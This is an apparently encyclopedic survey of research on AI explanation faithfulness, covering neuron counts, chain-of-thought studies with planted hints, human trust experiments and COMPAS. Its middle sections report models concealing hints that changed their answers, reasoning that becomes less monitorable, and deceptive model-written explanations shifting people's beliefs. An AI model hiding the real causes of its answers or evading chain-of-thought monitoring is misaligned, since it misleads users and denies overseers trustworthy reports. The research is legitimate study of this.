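Understanding each neuron would still not explain how thousands of them work together. In the network that does modular addition, a single hidden unit is easy to describe because its activation rises and falls at one frequency as the inputs change. But nobody could tell from that unit alone that the network adds by rotation, because the sum depends on many units at once. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* gives examples from larger models, in which the days of the week and the months of the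 year lie on loops in activation space, and a description of one neuron covers only part of such a loop.

Nanda's worry about safety also involves combinations of neurons. In an example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but an auditor with a true description of each neuron could still miss what the pair does. Even if each neuron independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, only about 35% of ten-neuron chains would consist entirely of such neurons.

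The number of neurons involved in each prediction also matters. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in their model's expert blocks, which are groups of neurons that the model uses only for some words, and increase its prediction error by only 2.9%. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the error may rise by no more than that. In four families of models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

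| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This study measures how many neurons matter, not how readable they are, so it doesn't refute Cammarata's 90% figure or Cammarata's expectation that larger models will have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. But a complete account of one predicted word in the largest Gemma 3 model would have to cover about 286,000 neurons and the connections between them. Nobody could follow an account of that length without summarising it, and the summary would need testing like any other explanation.

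In June 2026, a few months before this dispute, Horvitz and West warned that people's understanding of AI systems was lagging behind what the systems could do. The counts from inneratom-ai give this warning some support, because larger models contain more to understand. Cammarata's work suggests that more capable models can also speed up interpretation, because AI tools now label neurons that his team could not interpret in 2023. But his clearest before-and-after comparison is on GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, and even there about three in ten of the sampled neurons still had no single main meaning.

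## Language models' explanations of their own answers

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer. Researchers call the reply a self-explanation. It takes a minute to read, while a full account of how a large model produced one word might have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes several kinds of self-explanation. A model may list the words in the question that mattered most, or describe a change to the question that would have changed its answer. It may also write out its reasoning before it answers, called a chain of thought.

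A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A chain of thought can therefore help produce the answer that follows it. An explanation that the model writes after its answer played no part in producing that answer, so it can only describe how the model reached the answer, and that description may be true or false.

### Why self-explanations sound right

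Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, so a model asked for its reasons tends to give the ones people usually give for that sort of answer. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its responses. Raters can tell whether an explanation is clear and sensible, but they can't check it against the model's computation. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that this training rewards plausibility, and suspect that it may make explanations less faithful. The training doesn't require explanations to be true. Zhong and colleagues deliberately trained copies of Gemma to cite facts that the copies' rules never used, and the copies did so confidently.

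Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation lists the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, and the doctor accepts the prediction because these factors seem sensible. But the model actually relied on the day of the week of the appointment. A faithful explanation would have looked absurd, and the doctor would have known to ignore the prediction. They don't think every user needs faithfulness, though. A student who asks for the value of 5! is better off seeing 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 than learning that the model had memorised 120.

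Evidence is mixed on whether training with ratings makes explanations less faithful. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found signs that it does when developers use reward models, which score responses automatically during training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 saved at different points in training, and found signs that its explanations became more faithful in the later stages. The two studies measured faithfulness differently, so they may not conflict.

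More plausible explanations may also be more faithful on average. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports that explanations GPT-4o rated as more plausible tended to score higher on a test of faithfulness, though the sample was small. Larger models gave better explanations in general, which could alone produce this correlation. The correlation would not help a reader decide whether a particular explanation is true.

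### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. They used circuit tracing to see how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum, and another worked out its last digit. The second path adds 6 and 9 and finds that the sum ends in 5, so if the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95.

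When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Claude had used a different method. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing it. Checking Claude's answer would not have shown that its explanation was wrong, because both methods give 95.

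The same researchers found one chain of thought that was faithful and one that apparently was not. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, they could see features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to that answer. The missing calculation is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the two addition paths, because Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, and the calculation could have been in the part it missed.

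### Leaving out a cause and misdescribing the steps

When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it correctly identified the two numbers as causes of its answer but described the wrong steps. A model's explanation can also give real reasons but omit another, as when an explanation of loan advice leaves out the influence of the applicant's gender.

These failures need different tests. An auditor can find the missing cause by changing the applicant's gender and running the model again. Changing the numbers in the sum wouldn't show as directly that Claude doesn't carry the 1, so the researchers had to look inside the network.

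Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, defines faithfulness entirely in terms of causes, by comparing the concepts that an explanation implies influenced the answer with those that actually did. To find the actual influences, Matton had another language model change some of the concepts in each question, then estimated how much each change affected the answer. Some explanations left out social bias on questions designed to reveal it, and some made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced answers to medical questions. The account of 36 + 59 would pass a test like this, since both numbers affect the answer.

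### Planting a hint

Most experiments on chains of thought look for causes of the model's answer that its explanation leaves out. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts that pushed the model towards a particular answer, for example by arranging the options so that the right answer always came first. Agarwal and colleagues describe how the model's explanations shifted along with its answers. In one example, a model had to judge whether "David Silva took a throw in" was a plausible sentence about football. It chose option B, "plausible", saying that throw-ins are common and Silva is skilful. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and said that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throw-ins.

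In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in experiments on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). When further training rewarded models for using hints, they used them more but mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

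Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered every question without a hint. It then answered again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged this:

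acknowledgement rate = switches with an acknowledgement / all switches to the hinted option

He scored the 10,276 switches in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, he searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and asked three language models about any case where he found none.

| What the hint claimed | Switches | Acknowledged, judged by Sonnet (%) | Acknowledged, phrase search first (%) |
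|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Overall, Sonnet found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases and the phrase search in 82.6%. The difference is largest for the professor. A model might write that the professor favours C, go through the options itself and settle on C. The phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet may classify the reasoning as independent of the professor. Young says that the models' rankings were stable between the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B came first with one and seventh with the other.

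Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, because any change to a prompt can change an answer. A sixth "hint" only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and 186 answers switched to it. If a similar number of the 650 switches in the first row were unrelated to the hint, and none of those mentioned it, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Many answers would still have changed because of the hint without acknowledging it.

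Estimates of DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness vary widely with the design of the study. Chen and colleagues got 39%, Chua and Evans 59% and Young 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, his judge was more lenient, and the model's host may have updated it in the meantime. In another study that Young cites, R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the general point that conclusions about faithfulness can depend on the test, the task and the model. Comparisons within one study are safer. For example, Chua and Evans gave the same test to a DeepSeek model without reasoning training, which described the influence of the cue only 7% of the time.

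Users may see less than these figures suggest, because many products show them only the final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers.

### Hints in newer models

Larger and more recent models also leave out causes of their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Each prompt contained evidence of the user's preferences, for example that she was liberal or conservative. This evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The model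 then answered a question to which the preference might be relevant, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees.

Among answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how often the chain of thought included an explicit decision to tailor the answer, a stricter measure than counting mentions of the hint. For all 15 models, such decisions appeared less often when the evidence came from a tool rather than a user message, and when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

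Gema and colleagues do not show that the preference caused each matching answer. Every scenario came with evidence for both sides, so a model that ignored the evidence and picked a side would match the preference about half the time. The actual rate was 43% to 58%, depending on the type of evidence. They included only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence, which makes an effect more likely. Still, in some cases where the chain of thought mentions no decision, the model may not have made one.

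Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions on standard benchmarks. For instance, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, then "yes" again with the rivers reversed, and support each answer with a different argument. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

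*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the hint is a professor's opinion, which makes a model look at option C first. The model then writes an argument for C that determines its answer. The argument accurately describes the last part of the process, but it leaves out why the model looked at C first, which a reader would need to know to tell whether the model defers to professors.

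### When the answer depends on the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this differently, by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the model's answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably reached it some other way, and the written reasoning could be false without changing the answer. They found that answers depended more on the reasoning as models grew to 13 billion parameters, and less in larger models.

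The test may partly measure ability, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) suggests. A model that can solve a problem without writing out any steps will give the same answer after researchers delete its reasoning, even if every deleted step accurately described what it did. The result therefore does not have to mean that larger models describe their reasoning less accurately.

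Harder problems should make a model's written steps more informative, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. It can add 36 and 59 at once, but for a long calculation it may have to write down intermediate results and use them. Researchers can therefore replace a hint that gives the letter B with one that tells the model to multiply 17 by 23, add 6, divide by 4 and turn the remainder into a letter, with A as 0 and B as 1. Dividing 397 by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, which gives B. A model that can't do this calculation without writing out steps has to show its working to use the hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that this effect, which Emmons and colleagues had found in Gemini models in 2025, held across eleven models.

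Even then, the chain of thought shows only what passes from one step to the next. If a model writes "17 × 23 = 391" and uses the result, a reader knows that 391 mattered but not how the network multiplied. A written step can also influence a model's answer without the model later mentioning it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) showed this by inserting a sentence into a model's own reasoning, for example that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name.

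OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its chain of thought reveals misbehaviour less well.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint experiments become less useful as models get harder to influence with hints. They prefer to ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked for explanations. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a second question that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

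(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is 10/30, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average score was highest for predictions of diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas about car crashes (6.0%). *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test in which both people and language models made the predictions, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

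Most of this benefit doesn't require any information about the model's computation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by 1.7 to 3.0 points in the other four families. The replacements provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, although they were based only on the question and the answer. The remaining 5% to 12% is evidence that models' explanations contain some information about themselves that other models' explanations lack. Some of it may come from the chain of thought, which was available only to the original model, but the Gemma models' own explanations had a small advantage even without one.

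The score is also closer to fidelity than to faithfulness, because it measures whether an explanation predicts outputs near one case. Claude's claim that it carries the 1 would predict its answers to similar sums very well. A good prediction may be enough for a loan applicant who wants to know what would change the decision, but an auditor who wants to know how the model reached the decision needs other evidence.

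Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men. Anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would drive straight on again, and would not have suspected that the victims' sex mattered. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could explain a single reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same here.

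## Experiments on what people find convincing

Mayne and colleagues mostly used language models in place of human readers of explanations. Other researchers have tested whether people notice when an explanation is false and whether a true one improves their decisions.

### A bail model that used race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a false explanation could make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use or ignore. Most wanted it to ignore race and gender. The facts they most wanted it to use were previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender to predict who would flee or commit another crime, and left out the two facts the students most wanted it to use.

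The model was a set of readable rules. In the main test, 41 students each saw either those rules or, in most cases, one of three surrogates that imitated the model, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model (%) | Would deploy it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100 | 9.1 |
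| First surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9 | 10 |
| Second surrogate | No | No | 97.3 | 70 |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2 | 88 |

The groups had only about ten students each, so 9.1% is one person in eleven. Chance could easily explain the gap between 70% and 88%, but the gap between 10% and 70% is harder to explain that way.

The students responded sensibly to what they read, rejecting the model when they saw race and gender in the rules and usually accepting it when they didn't. But they couldn't have known from the third surrogate that it was false. The surrogate matched the model so well because other facts about defendants correlate with race and gender, as the district did with arrests. Lakkaraju and Bastani had even warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

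Six other students could question the explanation system, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to show how well such questioning works, and it depends on readers knowing what to ask. The paper calls its participants domain experts, though only 16 of the 47 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions. A practising judge might be more suspicious but would have no more information.

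### Explanations with nothing in them

In a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher with five pages to copy asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. Of those who heard no reason, 60% agreed. When the researcher claimed to be in a rush, 94% did. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gives the listener no new information, 93% still agreed.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a nutrition app. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them. A third got fuller ones that mentioned calories, nutritional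 values and how certain the system was.

| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With ten people in each group, the difference between 8 and 6 means little, and Eiband and colleagues did not run statistical tests. They also fixed the recommendations in advance instead of using an algorithm, so the fuller explanations described calculations that never took place. All ten people who read those explanations still said they trusted the algorithm.

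Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare new explanations with empty ones, as a drug trial compares a pill with a placebo. Researchers who compare an explanation only with no explanation can't tell whether its content made any difference.

An odd-looking explanation can also make people trust a model less than it deserves. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people in an image classification task underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A developer who wants people to trust a model therefore has a reason to prefer sensible-looking explanations over faithful ones.

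### False reasons for believing the news

Language models can easily write false explanations in large numbers. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 Americans to rate statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), then showed them feedback from an AI system and let them change their ratings. Some people saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. Some of the verdicts were wrong, and the reasons given with those verdicts supported the wrong answer.

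For false headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief by about 0.7 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.3. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by about 1.7 points, and adding a reason lowered it by another 0.7. People who scored high on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably less influenced.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and part of the difference may come from the scale. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one.

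Readers did find an explanation less credible when its reason did not logically support its verdict. This gives little protection against a false explanation of a model, which can still be logical. For example, "The model refuses everyone who earns less than £20,000, and you earn £18,000" is a valid argument for a refusal, even if the model never used income. The explanations in this experiment were arguments about the news, not descriptions of how GPT-3 had reached a verdict, so readers could in principle have checked them elsewhere. A loan applicant, however, usually can't check how a bank's model works.

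### Watching a model make a mistake

People might do better with true explanations. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ensured that the explanation was faithful by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that computed a weighted sum. For some participants the model used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others eight. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The predictions were almost always the same, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

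In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people guessed what price the model would predict for a flat, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the two-fact model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who used the eight-fact model with its weights hidden. On ordinary flats, people would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's price instead of adjusting it.

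The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the second and third bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't, even though they had the information to spot the problem. The same happened in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

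Distraction seems to have been the cause. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw its weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note that pointed out the unusual flats, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. People who saw all eight weights were also the worst at guessing the model's predictions, behind even those who saw no weights.

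These participants were laypeople paid a flat fee regardless of how well they did, and a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms. The experiments show that being able to follow a calculation doesn't make people check it. Readable models can still be useful, because someone who looks for the fault can find it in the weights.

### Challenging a credit decision

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers and got a similar result in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator. They asked each of 8,860 British adults to accept or challenge a simple algorithm's decisions on five imaginary credit applications. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data about the applicant, and others because its rule was poor.

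One group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, and another saw which facts mattered most. A third group saw the two combined, and a fourth also saw the exact rule. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident that they could judge its decisions, but on average they were worse at judging them.

The list of data worked best overall. It helped people notice when the algorithm had ignored something important, but made them worse at noticing that a piece of data was wrong. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information may make an error harder to spot, which would fit the experiments with flats. They also suggest that people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether it is a good rule. Every group got an explanation, so the study can't show whether any of them was better than no explanation.

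Two other studies had similar findings. In *Are model explanations useful in practice*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) report that explanations did not help people detect fraud or match papers with peer reviewers. In *Critical empirical study on black-box explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) used a representative panel of consumers and found that post-hoc explanations tended to give partial and biased information about the algorithm. They could also divert attention from what a company wanted to withhold. John-Mathews argues that researchers should test what people can do with an explanation and also ask how they rate it.

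However, Danry and colleagues cite studies in which explanations improved decisions or made people rely less on AI systems that were wrong. In one, Buçinca and colleagues limited people's access to an AI's advice on healthy food to make them think for themselves. This reduced overreliance, though people found it more tiring. Making people estimate prices before they saw the model may have helped for the same reason. In both cases the improvement came from changing when people saw the advice, not from making the explanation more faithful.

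### The illusion of explanatory depth

One proposed reason why explanations mislead people is that people overestimate how well they understand complicated things. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how the devices worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Similarly, someone who has read a short explanation of a model may feel that the matter is settled and stop checking.

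The nutrition app results fit this well. Eight of the ten people who read empty explanations felt that they understood how the algorithm processed the data, though the explanations had taught them nothing about it. The credit experiment fits too, since more detail made participants more confident but worsened their judgement. However, those participants rated their confidence just after answering three questions about how the algorithm worked. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, having to explain a device made people less sure that they understood it. If the credit participants had the same illusion, answering questions was not enough to remove it.

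The illusion does not explain the bail experiment. All three surrogates were detailed sets of rules and should have given readers a similar feeling of understanding, yet 10% of one group trusted the model and 88% of another did. The students understood the rules they read but wrongly assumed that the model followed them. Doubting their own understanding would not have revealed that the model used race.

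It also explains little about the New York flats. People who saw the two-fact model did understand it better, as their guesses showed. They were slightly more confident in its predictions in the first experiment but not in the second, and they did not follow it more closely on ordinary flats in either. A note about the odd flats nearly removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights, which suggests that people had overlooked the bathrooms rather than overestimated how much they knew.

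None of these studies tested this directly by repeating the original experiment with models. To do that, researchers would ask people to rate their understanding of a model, have them write out how it reaches a decision, and then ask them to rate their understanding again.

### How rarely researchers ask

Most papers on explainable AI report no test of whether people can use the explanations. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) identified 18,254 papers in the field. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people. Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, a Croatian news report, gives the number as 126 and quotes the researchers as saying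 they had expected 30% to 40%.

The true share is probably higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" next to words such as "experiment", "test" or "interview", but not next to "study". A paper whose abstract described "a user study with 50 doctors" would have been among the 18,001 that nobody read, unless it also used one of the other phrases. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they missed nine tests out of ten, the share would be only 7%. They also cite Nauta and colleagues, who reviewed 300 papers from leading conferences and found that about one in five had evaluated a method with users. That sample was much smaller and more selective, but the reviewers did not depend on a phrase in the abstract in the same way.

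Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Other tests only measured whether people found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. The experiment with the nutrition app suggests that an empty explanation could pass such a test.

### Explanation as communication

Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, which communicates nothing until the receiver understands it. By this standard, an explanation that no reader can use, such as a complete record of a network's multiplications, fails no matter how accurately it describes the model.

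Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision. Their example is software that detects fake product reviews. The usual explanation highlights the words that most influenced the classifier, but real and fake reviews use much the same words, so the highlights mean little to shoppers. The researchers asked ten people how they spot fakes, and the answers included missing personal detail and exaggerated praise. They then had ChatGPT classify reviews and explain its verdicts in those terms. They state that their prompt was not meant to reproduce the classifier's internal logic.

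In one experiment, 166 online shoppers saw both kinds of explanation for six reviews. They rated the written explanations as easier to understand, more satisfying, more persuasive and more helpful for deciding.

The shoppers rated the explanations, but nobody measured whether they became better at spotting fakes. ChatGPT had classified every review in the test correctly, so shoppers persuaded by its explanations were always right to agree. The study therefore can't show what happens when the classifier is wrong, which is when a persuasive explanation does harm. The highlighted words came from a different classifier, so the study compared two systems as well as two styles of explanation. One of the questions used to measure understandability was which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, but the shoppers had no way to know.

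The argument is still good for some purposes. A shopper mainly wants to know whether to believe a review. She can check a reason such as "It praises the kettle without mentioning any detail of using it" by rereading the review, and the reason is useful even if the classifier relied on something else. But a customer whose honest review the site removed wants to know why the classifier flagged it. If the site gives him a reason the classifier never used, he may add detail to his review and see it removed again. He needs an explanation that is both readable and faithful, and asking readers can only show whether it is readable.

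Tests of understanding are better than ratings, but they don't establish faithfulness either. If researchers had asked the law students to predict the bail model's decisions using the third surrogate, students who applied its rules correctly would have matched the model 98.2% of the time, and the explanation would have looked excellent. To show that it was unfaithful, the researchers would have had to change only the race of some defendants and run the model again.

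## Explanations of deployed systems and what the law asks of them

Lakkaraju and Bastani could check what their bail model relied on because they had built it. People who want to check a deployed system often have only its outputs and whatever explanation its owner offers.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It fitted a statistical model to the scores, using each defendant's race, age, sex, criminal history and later offences. With the other factors held equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

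Rudin and two colleagues replied in 2020 that this did not show that COMPAS uses race. Like the district rule, ProPublica's model was a surrogate that might fit well for the wrong reason. ProPublica had reported that the COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race. Rudin and her colleagues found that the scores seemed to vary nonlinearly with age and, after accounting for this, did not necessarily depend on race.

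An invented score shows how the mistake can happen. The score gives 10 points to anyone aged 18 to 20 and 6 points to anyone aged 21 to 24, and does not use race. An analyst's model puts all these people in a single under-25 group. If three quarters of the Black defendants in this group are under 21, but only a quarter of the white defendants are, Black defendants will average 9 points and white defendants 7. In the analyst's model, the two-point difference will appear to be an effect of race.

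Rudin and her colleagues could not prove that COMPAS ignores race either, since they also worked from its outputs. Only someone with the formula could determine whether it uses race. Even a formula without race might use answers that correlate with race, such as whether a defendant's parent has ever been in prison.

ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. This finding, ProPublica's best known, doesn't depend on how COMPAS works. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that a given score meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

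Both sides' figures can be right, even for a model that never sees race. Suppose a court flags anyone with three or more prior arrests, and there are 100 people in each of two groups:

| | Flagged | Flagged and rearrested | Not flagged | Not flagged but rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| Group B | 20 | 12 | 80 | 24 |

In both groups, police rearrest 60% of the people with a flag and 30% of those without one. But 55 people in group A stay out of trouble, and the court has flagged 20 of them, or 36%. In group B it has flagged 8 out of 64, or 12.5%. In 2017, Chouldechova set out the relationship behind such results:

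false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here p is the share of the group whom police rearrest, v is the share of flagged people whom police rearrest, and s is the share of rearrested people whom the court had flagged. If p differs between two groups, then v, s and the false alarm rate can't all be equal across the groups unless the predictions are perfect.

Unequal false alarm rates are therefore weak evidence that a model uses race, but they can still be a good reason to object to it. A man who would not have reoffended may spend months in jail because of his score, and this happens more often to people in the group with the higher false alarm rate, whether the formula contains race or only prior arrests. ProPublica needed only the scores and later criminal records to show that the rates were unequal, but it would have needed a faithful account of the formula to show that COMPAS relied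 on race.

### When the explainer and the applicant want different things

A company that explains its own model may prefer an explanation that protects the company. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In cooperative settings, the people providing the explanation want it to be right, as when engineers look for bugs or a firm develops a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial setting. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so the bank benefits from an explanation she can't contest. She will probably ask only once, so the bank also has little reason to build her trust.

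The bank has so many explanations to choose from that it doesn't have to lie. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a standard German credit dataset, which has 20 facts about each person. Different attribution methods also gave markedly different results for the same decision, an instance of the disagreement problem.

The bank can also influence the explanation through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed in 94% of cases, but SHAP could give quite different explanations when they made the same prediction. In the credit data, for a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

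SHAP also needs a reference group to compare the applicant with, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose a lender calculates

score = income in thousands of pounds + 5 × years at current address

and refuses anyone who scores below 60. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has lived at her address for four years scores 50. Her SHAP values depend on whom the lender compares her with:

| Reference group | Average income | Average years at address | Value for income | Value for address |
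|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £45,000 | 4 | −15 | 0 |
| Applicants who only just passed | £32,000 | 5.6 | −2 | −8 |

Both rows are correct by SHAP's definition. The first attributes the unfavorable result to her income, and the second attributes it mostly to her short time at the address. Researchers have also built models whose explanations hide what the models rely on.

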